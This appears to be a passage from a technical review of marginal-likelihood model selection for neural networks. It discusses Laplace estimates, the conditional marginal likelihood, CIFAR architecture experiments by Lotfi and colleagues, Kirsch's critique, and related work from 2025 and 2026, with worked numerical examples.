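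Lyle and colleagues checked the method on three selection problems for linear models. In one, the task was to choose how many of 30 input features to use, when only 15 carried any information about the outcome. In all three problems, the model that was best by their estimates was also best by the exact marginal likelihood. They also compared two networks in the infinite-width limit on handwritten digits, a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, and a fully connected one. The convolutional network had the higher bound, and its one-step losses shrank as data accumulated.

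### From proofs to trained networks

Lyle and colleagues offer a conjecture and some experiments for ordinary networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one small batch of data at a time. They replace the bound with the sum of the training losses over the whole run. On FashionMNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothing, this sum correlated strongly with test loss across convolutional networks that differed in depth, width and filter size. The results are averages over ten runs.

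They also trained a linear combination of the networks. They had proved that, if the models' errors are uncorrelated and their predictions correlate equally with the target, the best combination gives the greatest weight to the model with the highest lower bound. Each weight is then inversely proportional to the model's residual variance, so residual variances of 1 and 4 give weights in the ratio 4 to 1. In the experiments, the networks with lower test loss did get more weight. The units in the last hidden layer of a single network behaved the same way, on FashionMNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes.

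These experiments support training speed as a predictor of test performance. They are much weaker evidence about the marginal likelihood, because nobody computed it for these networks. Also, the sum of training losses is a forecast score only during the first pass through the data, when each batch is new to the network. In a run of 100 passes, 99% of the terms measure how well the network fits images it has already trained on.

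Ru, Lyle and others applied the idea to neural architecture search in 2021. Architecture search compares many network designs, and training each one to completion takes a lot of compute. Their estimators use only the training losses, so they need no validation set. One sums the losses over all passes through the data, another sums only the most recent ones, and a third takes a moving average that discounts the early passes. The last two drop or discount the early losses, much as the conditional marginal likelihood drops the first terms.

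Lotfi and colleagues tested the claim that fast learners generalise better on six image classifiers, from LeNet (62,006 parameters) to VGG19 (about 20 million). They trained each one on sets of 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some networks that did well with few images fell behind with many, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In the main text, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet do better with few images and ResNet-18 and VGG19 do better with many, whereas in the appendix, DenseNet121 and VGG19 trade places. In both versions, ResNet-18 overtakes GoogLeNet.

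The Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood correlated positively with the test log score at small training sizes and negatively at large ones, while the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively at every size. With only six networks, the correlations are noisy. If there were no relationship, a rank correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.45.

### Tuning weight decay during training

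In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) applied MacKay's approach to much larger networks. They used the Laplace approximation and replaced the matrix of second derivatives with a Gauss–Newton approximation, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs. Their marginal likelihood estimate is differentiable with respect to the prior precision, so they could update the precision during a single training run.

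This saves considerable computation and data, because choosing among ten values of weight decay by validation takes ten training runs and keeps the validation images out of training. On standard regression and image-classification data sets, Immer and colleagues' method outperformed cross-validation and manual tuning. The gains were largest for calibration (how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) and for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

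They also used the estimate to choose between architectures after training, without any validation data. They wrote that "we only need to choose the model with a higher LML value", where LML stands for log marginal likelihood. This is a stronger claim than the one about weight decay. Within one architecture, a poor estimate can still peak in roughly the right place if its error changes little with the precision. Comparing architectures also requires the errors to be similar across networks of different sizes.

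### Twenty-five networks on CIFAR

Lotfi and colleagues tested this claim in 2022 by repeating Immer and colleagues' experiments on 25 architectures, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some were plain convolutional networks (CNNs) with up to five blocks and 2 to 32 channels in the first layer. The others were residual networks (ResNets), which add shortcut connections around layers, with 8 to 32 layers on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 101 on CIFAR-100. They trained every network for 250 passes through the training data.

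They estimated each network's marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation and measured the test accuracy of its Bayesian model average over 20 posterior draws. They compared the networks' rankings on these two measures using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the two rankings of 25 models were unrelated, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

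With the prior precision fixed at 100, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy. Lowering the precision to 0.1 and then to 0.001 made the correlation increasingly negative, so the marginal likelihood tended to favour the worse networks. The precision had little effect on the accuracies. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the precision went as low as one millionth.

The formula from the section on MacKay shows how the sign can change. Suppose a larger network fits each of 50,000 training images better by 0.05 nats, or 2,500 nats in total. It has 1,000 additional directions with $h_i=1{,}000$, and the additional weights have a typical size of 0.1.

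| Prior precision | Cost of the additional weights (nats) | Advantage of the larger network (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,699 | +801 |
| 0.1 | 4,606 | −2,106 |
| 0.001 | 6,908 | −4,408 |

The data determine the weights well at all three prior precisions, so the forecasts hardly differ. But each 100-fold reduction in precision still lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats per direction. With enough such directions, the smaller network always ends up with the higher marginal likelihood.

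Next, they tuned the precision with Immer and colleagues' procedure, updating it every five passes. The tuning selected high precisions, and the correlation with accuracy became positive. The correlation was higher with a separate precision for each layer than with a single precision for the whole network, as MacKay had observed.

A single tuned precision gave a positive correlation across the CNNs and ResNets together, but a negative one among the CNNs alone. Pooling two families can hide a complete failure within one of them. Suppose 12 of the 25 networks are CNNs and the marginal likelihood ranks them in exactly the wrong order, but it ranks the 13 ResNets correctly and above all the CNNs. If every ResNet is also more accurate than every CNN, the overall Spearman correlation is 0.78.

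| Criterion | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood, precision fixed at 100 | Positive |
| Marginal likelihood, low fixed precision | Negative, more so as the precision falls |
| Marginal likelihood, one tuned precision | Positive overall, negative among CNNs |
| Marginal likelihood, one tuned precision per layer | Positive, and higher than with one precision |
| Conditional marginal likelihood | Positive at high and low precisions |
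| Validation log score of the Bayesian model average | Positive, about as high as the conditional marginal likelihood |
| Validation log score of a single trained network | Negative overall at low precisions |

Lotfi and colleagues do not regard tuning as a general solution, because the theory gives no rule for how many precisions to tune. One for the whole network is too few, but with a separate prior mean and variance for every weight, the prior could concentrate on the trained weights, and the marginal likelihood would then measure only the fit to the training data. One per layer worked here, but they learned this by checking against the test set.

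### What the conditional version measured

In their conference talk, Lotfi and colleagues said of this experiment that the conditional marginal likelihood is aligned with generalisation "for all prior precisions". Their procedure makes the result less surprising. They trained each network on 80% of the training data, fitted a Laplace approximation on the same 80%, and multiplied its covariance by a factor chosen to give the best accuracy on another 5%. They then scored the remaining 15%, which is 7,500 images if the full training set has 50,000.

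The best factors were generally between 0.001 and 0.1, which shrinks the posterior's standard deviations by a factor of 3 to 32. The conditional score is therefore computed from a posterior already adjusted to predict held-out images well. The full marginal likelihood got no such adjustment in the runs with a fixed precision, so the comparison favors the conditional version.

Twenty draws are also too few to estimate the conditional marginal likelihood, which is the joint probability of all the held-out images. If the draws differ by 0.01 nats per image, their totals over 7,500 images differ by 75 nats. The log of the average then reduces to the score of the single best draw minus $\log 20 \approx 3$ nats. Averaging the draws separately for each image gives a stable number, but this number is the ordinary validation score of the Bayesian model average. The paper describes its calculation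 as the log predictive likelihood of the held-out data, which could mean either.

In this comparison, the ordinary validation score correlated with accuracy about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood did. The experiment is therefore good evidence for scoring an averaged forecast on held-out images, but little evidence that scoring the images jointly is better than scoring them separately.

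The largest CNNs did not fit the pattern. They were accurate but had low conditional marginal likelihoods because they were overconfident. A more accurate network can have a worse log score. Suppose one network is right on 80% of images and always gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9%. On the other 20%, the true label gets at most 0.1%, so the average log score is −1.38 at best. A second network is right on only 75% of images and gives its chosen label a probability of 80%. If the true label gets 5% whenever this network is wrong, its average log score is −0.92, which is better.

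Lotfi and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which softens a network's probabilities by a common factor, and the correlation among the CNNs improved. They add that overconfidence widens the gap between joint and separate scores. Suppose one posterior draw gives two held-out labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The joint probability is 0.09, but the product of the averaged forecasts is 0.25. If both draws give both labels a probability of 0.5, both calculations give 0.25.

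The marginal likelihood has the same weakness because it is a sum of log scores. Even when computed exactly with an excellent prior, it could rank an overconfident network below a less accurate one. A researcher who cares only about accuracy needs either calibrated networks or a criterion that measures accuracy directly.

They also repeated the conditional calculation for CNNs using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics instead of the Laplace approximation. This method adds noise to the training steps so that the weights move through the posterior. They left out data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) because it has no clear Bayesian interpretation. At precisions of 100, 1 and 0.0001, the conditional score again correlated with accuracy and the test log score, except for the largest, poorly calibrated networks.

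### Is the criterion at fault, or the Laplace approximation?

Sampling cannot check the full marginal likelihood in the same way, because draws from the prior over a network's weights never land near weights that fit the data. Every negative correlation in the CIFAR experiments therefore involves a Laplace estimate. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that nearly all their other experiments use exact values and support the same conclusion.

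Part of the failure clearly comes from the approximation. In the study of six networks, the Laplace estimate was lower for networks with more parameters. A single Gaussian also leaves out the equivalent copies of a network made by reordering its channels. This omission is about 2,700 nats for one convolutional layer with 512 channels and 27,000 nats for ten such layers, enough to reverse many comparisons between wide and narrow networks.

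The dependence on the prior precision is harder to attribute to the Laplace approximation. The number of reorderings does not change with the precision, so the error they cause stays the same, while the penalty for a vague prior grows as the precision falls. Exact calculations have this penalty too. For the Gaussian mean and the polynomials, widening a prior lowered the exact marginal likelihood by about the log of the widening factor and barely changed the forecasts. An exact calculation for the CIFAR networks would probably show the same change of sign, but perhaps at a different precision.

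Valle-Pérez and Louis's function-space bound avoids both problems, and it tracked many of the differences in test error between architectures. Its prior comes from random initial weights, so they did not tune it and had no reason to make it vague. The calculation also does not count parameters.

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) argues that even exact marginal likelihoods can be unreliable for comparing misspecified models, and that a higher value does not imply better predictions even if the training and test data come from the same distribution.

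### Kirsch's critique of the conditional version

Andreas Kirsch's objection to averaging over part of a learning curve, discussed earlier with the simulated data, applies to both remedies, the training-speed estimators and the conditional marginal likelihood. The average can mislead when the model with the more suitable prior is also the more misspecified one. The poster *Bayesian Model Selection* demonstrates such a failure on a simple binary regression task.

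This can happen even after conditioning on 80% of the data. For example, suppose a model's loss after training on $i$ images is the gap between its log score and that of the best possible forecast, in nats per image. Model A has a suitable prior but can never describe the data exactly, and its loss is $0.0474+50/i$. Model B can describe the data exactly but starts from a poor prior, and its loss is $500/i$. Model B overtakes Model A at about 9,500 images.

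With 10,000 training images, model B will predict new images better than model A, by about 0.0024 nats each. But the conditional marginal likelihood of the last 2,000 images given the first 8,000 favours model A by about 5.6 nats, or roughly 275 to 1. An ordinary validation score favours model A even more, by about 18 nats, because it tests only the models trained on 8,000 images. LOO would on average favour model B, since it trains on all the images but one, though model B's total advantage of 24 nats would probably be smaller than the sampling noise across 10,000 images.

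Kirsch's objection applies to every method that trains on less data than the final model will have. It matters most when the curves cross late, but then the models usually perform similarly. With small data sets or a low cut-off, the averaged part of the curve is wider and the mistake can hurt performance more. According to the poster, "low" data "can still be a lot". Lotfi and colleagues similarly judged that their six networks had far less data than the marginal likelihood would need to choose the right model reliably.

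Kirsch later responded to the paper by Lotfi and colleagues in a post for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"* challenges the paper's assumptions and evaluation, and examines how applicable and effective the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning. The weaknesses described above, the tuned posterior and the 20 draws, are a reason to take that question seriously, but they do not affect the Gaussian process experiments, where the conditional marginal likelihood has an exact formula.

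### Learning symmetries and data augmentation

The marginal likelihood has a better record at learning symmetries. Van der Wilk et al. (2018) and Immer et al. (2022) used it to learn properties such as rotation invariance from training data alone.

Suppose the training set contains an image and its mirror image, with the same label, and there are two possible labels. A model that treats the images as unrelated gives the pair of labels a probability of $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$. A model that always gives mirror images the same label gives them a probability of $\frac12\times1=\frac12$. After training, both models fit the two images perfectly, so their training losses are the same. The Bayes factor in favor of the second model is 2 for each such pair, and $2^{100}$ for 100 pairs. If the symmetry does not hold, the Bayes factor favors the first model, because the data soon contain a pair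 with different labels, which the second model gives probability zero.

Learning data augmentation is a natural extension. If each altered copy of an image counts as a new observation, the same evidence enters the likelihood many times over. Instead, the model can average its forecast over random alterations $t$ of an image $x$, with a parameter $\phi$ that sets how strong they are. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

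$$\log\mathbb E_{t\sim q_\phi}\,p(y\mid t(x),w)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{t\sim q_\phi}\log p(y\mid t(x),w).$$

The right-hand side is the usual training objective with augmentation. If we average it over an approximate posterior for the weights, sum over the images and subtract the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior, we get a variational lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the averaged model. We can then maximise this bound over both $\phi$ and the approximate posterior, without a validation set.

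The looseness of the bound affects the choice of $\phi$. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on half of the altered copies and 0.5 on the other half, the left-hand side is −0.357 and the right-hand side is −0.399. Over 50,000 images, the difference adds up to about 2,100 nats. Stronger alterations usually make the forecasts vary more between copies, so maximizing the bound tends to select weaker augmentation than maximizing the exact marginal likelihood would.

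### The dispute since 2025

Work since 2025 has looked more at the effects of maximising the marginal likelihood than at new rankings of architectures. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, with deep ensembles, one of the most successful ways of improving a network's forecasts. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their predictions.

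The marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the highest likelihood of any single parameter setting. A prior that puts all its probability on settings with that highest likelihood reaches this limit. The posterior then equals the prior, because the data favour none of these settings over the others, and averaging over the posterior is the same as averaging over an ensemble of these settings. The argument applies to any model with a well-defined likelihood, not only to classifiers.

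The same argument confirms what Lotfi and colleagues said about tuning too many prior parameters. When the prior is completely free, the marginal likelihood equals the maximum training likelihood and includes no penalty. If every member of an ensemble fits the training labels equally well, a single network and an ensemble of ten have the same marginal likelihood, even though the ensemble usually predicts better.

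Estimation is also still a problem. The results of tuning on a Laplace estimate can depend heavily on how much of the curvature matrix the software keeps, as in Weber and colleagues' 2025 experiment. Selecting an architecture this way therefore partly selects for how well the approximation suits it.

Immer and colleagues' method has worked better for tuning a few prior precisions in a given network than for choosing between networks. Lotfi and colleagues found that tuning one precision per layer makes the ranking of architectures useful too, but they doubt that anyone could have known in advance that this was the right amount of tuning. The architectures compared were image classifiers trained on small images, and they were far smaller than current language models.

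In a workshop talk on the marginal likelihood, data compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, Fortuin (2026), a co-author of Immer's 2021 paper, argued that there is no practical way to define simplicity universally, because it always depends on a prior belief or a way of representing the problem. This qualifies the common claim that Bayesian inference prefers simpler models. The CIFAR experiments fit this view, since changing the prior precision from 100 to 0.001 changed which networks counted as simple but hardly changed how well any of them classified images.
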